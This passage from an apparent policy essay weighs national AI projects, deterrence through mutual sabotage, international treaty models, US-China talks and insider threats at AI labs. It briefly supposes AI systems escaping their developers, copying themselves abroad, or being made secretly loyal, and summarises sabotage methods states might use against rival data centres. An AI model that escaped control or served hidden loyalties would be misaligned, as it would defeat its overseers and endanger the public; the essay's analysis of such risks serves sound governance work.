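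This counts against the hope that a fence, a secret site and military discipline would solve the problem of insiders, though several private companies might well have done worse at keeping the secret.

The Manhattan Project is also a discouraging precedent for slowing down. The government could have stopped it at any time, but almost nobody in charge wanted to. Its founders feared a German bomb. By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left on moral grounds. In July 1945 dozens of scientists signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but President Truman probably never saw it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the four physicists who advised the government's committee on the bomb were not full members and that their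 advice was not binding.

Few people could hold the Manhattan Project to account while it lasted. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, and most members of Congress knew nothing about it. Aschenbrenner thinks an AI project shouldn't repeat this, and suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials.

### Staff, money and rival states

Ball doubts that a Manhattan Project for AI could employ foreign nationals, who he says make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier labs. Fermi's case shows that a government can make exceptions. But many of the wartime scientists had fled fascism and were desperate to beat Germany to the bomb. An AI researcher who disliked constant monitoring could take a well-paid job in another country, unless the project restricted people's freedom to leave, which Aschenbrenner expects.

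Ball also doubts that Americans would want hundreds of billions of tax dollars spent on data centres, when many already dislike the privately funded ones. The Common Dreams opinion piece *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and was preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. The Constitution requires just compensation, so a government that nationalised the company would have to pay its owners close to its market value. A merged project could keep private investors, but they would expect a return and might press for early releases.

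Adam Thierer makes a more general objection in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for political control or even public ownership, always for the same reasons. That is a good reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that they are always wrong, since few people wish that governments had left nuclear weapons to the market.

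A national project could also make China race harder. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how such a project could lengthen or shorten the American lead. Combining every American company's chips might give the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal the weights or even blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and the loss of competition might slow the American project. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it harder to defend a pause.

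Supporters can reply that China may lack the chips to catch up, and Forethought accepts that this would strengthen their case. But a Chinese chip shortage would also raise doubts about whether the project is needed. The essay *an ai manhattan project is not inevitable* argues that the atomic bomb is a poor comparison, because most military technology is protected by the difficulty of copying the industry behind it rather than by secrecy. If that is true of AI, chip controls may do more to preserve the American lead than a secret laboratory would.

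### One project or several

A single project could be easier to guard, since there would be fewer security systems to attack and more money to spend on each. Forethought is not convinced that this is decisive, because a single project would also be a more tempting target and, if it grew large enough, could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies.

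Forethought's main worry is that a single project would be easier to capture. Competing companies have the expertise to notice when a rival misbehaves, and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good models to stay in business, which gives many people access to advanced AI. A national project could promise to share its models, but its leaders could later break that promise without going bankrupt. Someone could also more easily make the only leading model secretly loyal to a particular person or group.

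Aschenbrenner answers that American institutions already restrain a government with overwhelming military force. But he also warns that the head of a private lab might seize power without help from employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. By the same reasoning, a president in charge of the same system would depend less on officers who might refuse illegal orders. Aschenbrenner hopes that democratic allies could be a further check, as Britain was meant to be under a secret 1943 agreement that neither country would use atomic weapons without the other's consent. In 1946, however, Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project that several governments would share from the start.

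Forethought concludes that centralising is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this is a best guess. It might change its mind if strong security proved possible for only one project, or if regulation failed to stop companies from racing. Its researchers also put the risk from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than many other estimates. Someone who thinks AI systems are far more likely to escape control might reasonably accept more political risk to gain the ability to pause development.

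Forethought also does not accept that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, the market can support at least two. Forethought's researchers think good arrangements matter more than the number of projects, and suggest a compromise. A central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models slightly behind the best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would keep some competition in the use of AI, but the people running the central project would still control the most capable model.

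## The fifth view: states bind or deter one another

A government that runs its own AI project, or licenses those of others, has no authority over developers abroad. If the United States halted a training run in Texas, a company in Hangzhou could continue its own, and Texans would still face the consequences. An engineered pathogen would not stop at a border, and an AI agent that escaped from its developer could copy itself to servers in other countries. Supporters of the fifth view conclude that states must either agree on limits or deter one another from dangerous AI development.

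An agreement could also weaken the most influential argument against regulation at home, that regulating would hand the lead to China. If China accepted the same limits and each side could check on the other, neither would fall behind by being careful. Without an agreement, the most reckless government sets the level of risk for everyone. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly put the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of 10 per cent or more of losing control to avoid lagging behind a rival.

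### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, think the United States and China can already hold each other back without a treaty. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

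They reason that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Its rivals would be at risk either way, so they would spy on the project and disable it before it succeeded. Each state can foresee this, which gives it a reason not to try. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM depends on striking first, before the dangerous system exists.

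The main activity that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to deter is fully automated recursive self-improvement, which it calls an "intelligence recursion". Its example is an AI researcher that works 100 times faster than a human, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

A state that saw a rival attempting this could respond in increasingly drastic ways:

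1. It spies on the developer's messages, staff and premises.
2. It secretly sabotages the project, for instance by corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often. It might use hackers, or bribe or blackmail an employee.
3. It openly attacks the data centre's cooling or power supply by computer, or deletes code.
4. It bombs the data centre or its power station.
5. It attacks many data centres, or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

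Hendrycks and colleagues think the early steps would usually be enough. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so engineers might not realise that someone had interfered. A developer could try to protect its data centre by burying it, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars.

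They also suggest ways to make the standoff safer. States should tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Inspections would help a rival tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs a chatbot. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report only whether a site complied, which would protect commercial secrets.

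All this depends on the labs remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that, and recommend security strong enough to stop well-funded terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but not the most capable states. They argue that stricter vetting would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. But it is difficult to leave labs vulnerable to Chinese intelligence without also leaving them vulnerable to others. For example, an employee who takes a foreign state's bribe to sabotage a training run could also sell the model's weights to a gang.

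### Keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors

Deterrence doesn't work well against terrorist groups, which may have no data centre to attack and may not fear retaliation. The second part of the strategy is therefore to deny them the means to do harm, drawing on the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological materials.

Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that identified the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. The chips could also use signal delays to estimate which country they were in, and shut down if someone moved them without permission. States would agree to ban releasing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist. Companies would verify the identity of customers who wanted access to hazardous abilities, and governments would test the safeguards.

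Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a licensing agency could keep up with best practice. They would rather presume that a developer is partly responsible if someone uses its model to cause great harm, and let the developer decide how to prevent such harm.

Rivals are more likely to agree on this part than on limits to their own power, because neither side gains from arming terrorists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and dismantle its former enemy's weapons under the Nunn–Lugar programme. Controls on chips would do little, however, once a dangerous model's weights were public.

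### Whether the threat would work

MAIM requires each side to know how far the other has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are a poor measure of progress because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost far less to develop than its American rivals. A state that missed such an advance might act too late. It might also attack a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service. Arnold adds that spies who monitor a project can also steal from it, so monitoring could speed up the race.

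Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say inspections and agreed warnings would make mistakes less likely. This is a good reply if both countries accept inspections. If they don't, states that have rehearsed sabotage and promised to use it may be quicker to act on a false alarm.

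Critics also ask what would trigger an attack. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the line is clear because a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* argues that the lines for AI development are unclear and that rivals could not monitor them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous research is a usable line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. For example, American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no state has tested how destructive it would have to be. But a developer could get round a ban on fully autonomous research by keeping one person nominally in charge, as easily as it could get round a domestic ban on self-improvement.

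A more basic problem with the incentives is that a state loses roughly as much by stopping its project as by having a rival sabotage it, as Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, point out. Even a state with a one-in-five chance of finishing in secret may as well try, because if it fails, it loses only a project it would otherwise have given up. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage would still slow the project, make it more expensive, and push its managers towards less risky methods. Threats against other targets would give the state more to lose by trying, but they could also turn a dispute over AI into a war between nuclear powers.

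Rehman and his colleagues also worry that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja think escalation is unavoidable if states are rational and don't cooperate, and they regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons, but that precedent is not very reassuring. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed perhaps 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. In June 2025 both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors within weeks, which made its programme harder to see. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to respond with, unlike China or the United States.

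### Four models for an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can lead to cooperation, because wary states will not accept limits unless they can detect and stop cheating. Others have proposed institutions that could set those limits or share the technology. The table shows how four of these institutions might work for AI.

| Model | Members | Powers | Verification | What developers keep |
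|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Potentially every state; the IAEA has about 180 | Inspects sites and reports breaches to the UN Security Council | Chip inventories, seals, cameras and visits to data centres | Building and selling models within the agreed limits |
| Joint laboratory, like CERN | States that pay for it; CERN has about 25 | Runs its own research, with no power over other laboratories unless members grant it | Members' staff see the work inside, but outside checks need a separate agreement | All work outside the laboratory, unless members restrict it |
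| Shared company, like Intelsat | Governments or companies they nominate, with votes weighted by investment | Owns and runs the system; members can promise not to build a rival | Shareholders inspect the company, but not outsiders | Contracts to build the system, and products based on it |
| Treaty that halts development, as MIRI proposes | A coalition led by the United States and China | Bans large training runs and some research | Chip tracking, monitored data centres and intelligence gathering | Existing models and small new ones |

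Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA. The agency is useful because it lets states check on countries they don't trust. Its inspectors count nuclear material and take samples that can reveal tiny traces of uranium. Inspectors could count chips too, but they would also need to know what the chips were running, since the same chips can be used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions.

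The IAEA also missed Iraq's secret weapons programme in the 1980s, even though inspectors were visiting the sites Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. More importantly, the treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons and doesn't subject their arsenals to inspection. An AI inspectorate would have to focus on the United States and China, the kind of powerful states that the IAEA mostly doesn't inspect.

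CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has brought together scientists from many countries since 1954. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to make its results generally available, but releasing the weights of a dangerous model would be reckless. CERN has also never needed to stop anyone building a secret collider, because a collider offers little military or commercial advantage. The American Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent. It would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority, but the Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the plan failed. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that a "CERN for AI" has interested policymakers less than a national project has.

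Intelsat, which some of Forethought's researchers have considered as a model, was more businesslike. A group of mostly Western countries founded it in 1964 to run communications satellites. The American company Comsat held about 61 per cent at first and managed the system. The other members accepted this because they wanted satellites they couldn't build themselves, and they gained more control under a permanent agreement in 1973. An AI version could start quickly with a few allies, whose votes might restrain an American president who wanted to misuse the system. But the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped to set up a competitor, and an AI version without China would likewise leave the main rivalry in place.

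MIRI researchers published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and require supervision of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Anyone who owns chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, an Nvidia model from 2022, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The treaty would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, because otherwise developers could build dangerous models below the limit.

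Governments could feasibly count chips, but they could hardly enforce the research ban without watching scientists closely. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want the abilities a halt would forbid, and that a treaty without verification would be ineffective. MIRI has drafted a treaty with detailed plans for verification, but concedes that the political will for it does not yet exist. The treaty also allows members to act against countries that endanger it, so it too relies on deterrence. *Refining MAIM* accepts that Hendrycks and colleagues describe the strategic problem correctly.

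None of the four models settles who pays if one country's AI harms people in another. An AI treaty could make states liable, as an existing treaty does for damage from space objects. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars under that treaty and eventually received 3 million. However, an AI agent would often be harder to trace than a satellite.

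### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council can bind every government without waiting for each to sign a treaty. In February 2004 the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted on television that he had sold nuclear technology abroad. His network had supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea through private businesses in several countries, including a Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts and whose owners said they didn't know what the parts were for. The main treaties on nuclear weapons dealt mostly with states, and many countries had few laws that could stop a private trafficker.

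That April the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which makes its decisions binding. States may not help non-state actors acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must pass and enforce laws against anyone who tries to make, obtain or use such weapons for terrorism, or who helps others do so. They must also guard related materials and control their borders and exports.

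Each government chooses its own laws and agencies. A committee of the Council collects reports from governments and helps arrange technical assistance, but it can't inspect or punish countries. Almost every state has reported at least once, though progress has been slow and uneven. Malaysia, for example, did not pass a comprehensive export-control law until 2010.

A similar resolution on AI could require states to make developers guard the weights of the most dangerous models, to control exports of advanced chips and to prosecute people who sell stolen weights. It would work alongside any of the four national arrangements, because each government could give the job to a regulator, an approved examiner or a national project. Developers would still answer to their own governments.

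The Council would have to decide whether publishing a model's weights counts as supplying them to non-state actors. Leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and China, like the United States, has a veto. A resolution of this kind also relies on governments to police their own territory, so it would help against gangs and terrorists but not against a government that used AI to repress its own citizens.

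### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have so far agreed to much less than any of this. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would take place "by November" and China's State Council as saying "in November". China's commerce ministry said the first exchange had already taken place during trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

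US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent explained the plans on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had agreed to create an incident channel but had not yet done so. The channel could be useful even without the power to inspect. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and disabled a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had ordered an attack. But a channel works only if someone answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon.

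Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of such an agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Xi's own remarks were more general, calling for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI always to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

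There appear to be no public reports of a separate session of the dialogue in November. The dialogue also gives neither country a way to check on the other's developers, and Trump opposes what he calls "any form of globalist regulation". Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, over China's objections. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could end the dialogue before either country has used the incident channel to send a warning.

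## Who should guard against employees and spies

Even if governments agreed to limit AI, they would keep spying on one another's developers, and a willing employee can get a spy past most of a company's defences. It is hard to say how often this already happens, because the public evidence is mainly a few court cases, complaints from former staff and one confident guess. News reports also sometimes confuse what prosecutors allege with what they have proved.

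### The court cases

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The company installed a camera, which filmed one of its engineers, Abdulrahman Alfozan, checking behind the television, according to the Associated Press article *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*. Federal agents arrested Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting oral communications, a crime that carries up to five years in prison, and he pleaded not guilty.

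Prosecutors have not brought spying charges against the engineer accused of secretly recording OpenAI meetings. Arguing against bail, they said he had often been in contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government and had uploaded some recordings to Dropbox, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026). But they told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A judge released him on a $1 million bond in November, saying "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret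 material on his computer. His trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers want a delay. OpenAI says it has no indication that he took model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors got further with Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and Google engineer who copied confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains. The trade-secret convictions stand, and Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI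 trade-secret theft*.

A background check when Google hired Linwei Ding would probably not have helped. Ding moved to the United States in 2010, joined Google in 2019 and began uploading files to a personal account only in May 2022, around the time a Chinese start-up was courting him. The uploads went on for almost a year. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that while he was pitching his own company in China, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was at the office. His sentence was one day short of a year in prison, more than the zero to six months that the judge gave as the standard range.

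Rival companies can also benefit from a disloyal employee. In 2025 xAI sued one of its former engineers, Xuechen Li, for allegedly taking trade secrets, and a month later it sued OpenAI. A federal judge dismissed the case against OpenAI for good on 15 June 2026, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports. She ruled that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, but did not decide whether Li took secrets.

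The best-proven case of a foreign state using an employee of an American technology company involves Twitter. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former employee and an American citizen, guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia. He had passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom in return for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint.

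### Warnings and guesses

In a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices described years of internal warnings about its security. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Staff took their concerns to its leaders and board, and some thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued for a national project a year later, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

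OpenAI replies that the repository does not contain model weights, that much of its most sensitive work sits in separate repositories with strict controls, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. In August it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. At least some of the warnings were evidently justified, since three researchers at the security company Hacktron say they got into the repository in July by breaking into employees' ChatGPT accounts with the help of an Anthropic model. Because outsiders can use insiders' logins in this way, the number of people with access matters even if all of them are loyal.

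Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, goes much further, telling a podcast that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies were already inside both companies. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports no evidence for the figure. He may be right, since a competent spy service would leave little evidence, but the same reasoning would support almost any number. Randy Watt told the Journal that catching one person means half a dozen more are out there. This is also a guess, and Watt has a financial interest in the threat because his firm carries out threat assessments for companies.

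None of these cases shows that anyone has stolen the weights of a frontier model, but people with authorised access have leaked the weights of lesser models. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving approved researchers its LLaMA model, somebody posted the weights online. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Both leaks came from outside the developer's staff, so a scheme that vetted only those staff would have missed them.

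### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which gave developers and officials a common way to describe how secure a lab is. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing or blackmailing staff, and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
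|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

In this table, a company at SL3 should be able to stop an employee who acts alone and has only ordinary means. An employee who gets equipment, money and advice from a foreign intelligence service is a much stronger opponent and belongs with the attackers at SL4 or SL5. In its newsletter, RAND urged AI companies to start at once by reducing the number of people authorised to access weights, setting up insider-threat programmes and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks.

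Others have since tried to turn the top security level, SL5, into something a company could build. The SL5 Task Force, a project with more than 50 participants from AI labs, data centres, chip suppliers and national security, covers insiders as well as computers, buildings and supply chains, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for the US government to lead a national effort that includes personnel security. Such a standard has no legal force on its own. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3 and describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access the company had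 given a contractor. The group could use the model, which is less serious than copying it.

Securing a model's weights would not protect what researchers know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better. These are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and some can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A recorder in a conference room could capture them, and encryption in the data centre would not prevent it. The report lists 44 ways to steal such insights and proposes a separate set of five security levels for them.

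### Vetting people or reducing access

A developer can make its staff more trustworthy or give fewer of them access to the weights. The effects can be very different. Suppose, for illustration, that 3,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of secretly serving someone else. If *n* people each have a chance *p*, the chance that at least one is disloyal is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

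| People with access | Chance per person per year | Chance of at least one disloyal person |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 95 per cent |
| 3,000 | 1 in 2,000, after better vetting | about 78 per cent |
| 50 | 1 in 1,000 | about 5 per cent |
| 50 | 1 in 2,000, after better vetting | about 2.5 per cent |

Even if very good vetting halved the danger from each person, the company would still probably have a traitor every year. Limiting access to 50 people reduces the risk far more, but over ten years that group would still have about a 39 per cent chance of including a disloyal person.

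A rule that nobody may handle the weights alone would help more, but only in a small group. The chance of having at least two disloyal people in the same year is about 0.1 per cent in a group of 50 and about 80 per cent in a group of 3,000, although the two would still have to find each other.

These figures assume that people turn disloyal independently, which is often wrong. A spy who recruits one engineer may ask to meet the engineer's friends, and a bitter dispute at work can alienate a whole team. If disloyalty comes in clusters, the chance of having any traitor is lower than the table suggests, but a company that has one is more likely to have several. The rule about working in pairs then gives less protection. Each person's risk of turning disloyal may also rise as the group shrinks, because a foreign service that had 3,000 possible targets would now concentrate on 50.

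Most researchers need to run the model, test it and train new versions, but don't need to copy its weights. A developer can let them do this work through software that never gives them the file. Limiting access this way slows some work down, which is why companies in a race put it off. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, the government has good reason to require every developer to limit access, so that none of them falls behind by doing it.

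### How three other industries divide the work

The United States already restricts who may handle military secrets, nuclear reactors and deadly pathogens, many of which are privately held. In all three cases, the government and the employer share responsibility for deciding who gets access, but they divide it differently in each.

| Industry | Who checks backgrounds | Who watches conduct | Who may bar a person |
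|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | A Pentagon agency, after the company sponsors the employee | The company's insider-threat programme; the agency also monitors official records | The government grants or revokes the clearance; the company can also withdraw access |
| Nuclear power plants | The plant's operator, with an FBI criminal-records check | Supervisors and colleagues, whom the operator must train to report worrying behaviour | The operator; the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also ban someone |
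| Laboratories with dangerous pathogens | The FBI looks for legal bars; for the most dangerous agents, the laboratory also assesses suitability | The laboratory | The health or agriculture department; the laboratory can also refuse access |

The state has the most control over personnel security at defence contractors. Investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign contacts, drug use and criminal record, and officials decide whether the risk of granting a clearance is acceptable. The company must appoint a senior official to run its insider-threat programme and report suspicious behaviour. A contractor's employee refused a clearance can ask for a hearing, but since a 1988 Supreme Court decision the courts have generally declined to second-guess the government's judgement. Foreign citizens can't get a clearance, though in rare cases they can get limited access.

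The operator of a nuclear plant decides day to day who may walk around unescorted. Government rules specify the checks it must make, including employment history, credit, references and a psychological assessment. Staff also take random drug and alcohol tests, and operators share information so that someone whom one plant has turned away can't simply apply to the next. The commission inspects the programme and can penalise the operator.

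The rules for pathogen laboratories start with a list of people the law excludes, such as those with serious criminal convictions and citizens of countries the government considers sponsors of terrorism. The FBI checks each applicant against the list, and approval lasts for up to three years. The check is quick and fairly objective, but it does little to identify people with clean records who have become dangerous.

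The nuclear scheme seems the best starting point for AI. It leaves daily decisions to the people who can see what an employee is doing, but does not let each company set its own standard, and it doesn't exclude foreigners. Its main weakness is that it screens for crime and instability more than for foreign recruitment. A developer can see that an engineer is uploading files, as Google could have with Ding, but cannot search intelligence records. Congress could therefore add a government counterintelligence check for the people who can copy weights or alter a training run. This would be much easier for 50 people than for 3,000. The FBI's regional offices already brief AI developers on the threats they face, according to Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024).

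The developer would still have to act first in an emergency, because an agency needs time to investigate. The agency would set the minimum rules, check that the developer follows them, and hear appeals. This arrangement would fail if the developer's own leaders were the threat.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, letters containing anthrax spores were posted to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked for two decades at the army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from, and some of his colleagues still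 doubt that he did it.

If the FBI was right, the attacker had a security clearance, and the government trusted him enough to help with the investigation. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists reviewed his medical records with a court's permission and reported in 2011 that he had a long history of mental illness and alarming behaviour that should have disqualified him. The army could have found this when vetting him, because he had signed forms allowing it to see his records, but nobody followed up.

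The FBI also said that Ivins had spent unusually long hours alone in his laboratory at night shortly before the letters went out. A rule against working alone would have made that harder, whatever his state of mind. An AI developer could require a second engineer to approve any copying of the weights, and keep logs that neither engineer can edit.

Suspicion can also fall on the wrong person. The FBI spent years pursuing Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist, before it turned to Ivins. The attorney general publicly called Hatfill a "person of interest". The government cleared him and agreed in 2008 to a settlement worth $5.8 million. An insider-threat programme at a company with thousands of staff will flag many people, most of them innocent.

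### Foreign researchers

Coxon wants mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring restrictions like those at aerospace companies. Several Trump administration officials consider Chinese employees at AI companies a security weakness, according to the Journal. China can pressure these employees by threatening their relatives at home, and its laws oblige citizens to help its intelligence services.

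The leading American labs, however, rely heavily on foreign researchers, and much of the world's top AI talent comes from China. If these researchers left, they would take their knowledge with them. The United States has made the mistake of driving out a foreign scientist before. In 1950 officials withdrew the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, because they suspected he was a communist. They kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme.

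Suspicion of a whole group can also drive away people nobody has accused. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, which targeted economic espionage but also led to several failed cases against academics. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The respondents were not a random sample, so the true share may be lower.

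Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty. Abouammo was American, as were the atomic spies Hall and Greenglass, and so far as anyone knows Ivins served no foreign power. A ban on Chinese staff would have excluded Ding, but also thousands of honest engineers. It would make more sense to check everyone who can access the weights for things like undisclosed foreign income or a second job with a rival.

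Only the government can settle much of this. Federal law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, except for jobs that require a security clearance. A developer that refused on its own initiative to hire anyone from China would probably break the law. It also has no good way to tell whether a foreign service is threatening an employee's parents.

State vetting is dangerous because a government can use it to bar critics as well as spies. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, after arguing against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and the Energy Department did not withdraw that decision until 2022. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, who had rejected his claims about the 2020 election, and suspended those of Krebs's colleagues at a cybersecurity company. If the White House could remove researchers from a lab it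 disliked, it might be able to halt the lab's work without ordering a shutdown. Any vetting law should therefore require the government to give written reasons for barring an employee and allow an appeal to someone who does not answer to the president.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Companies can misuse security rules too. A system that detects an employee sending documents to an outsider can't easily distinguish a spy from someone reporting a danger, and the company's managers decide how to respond.

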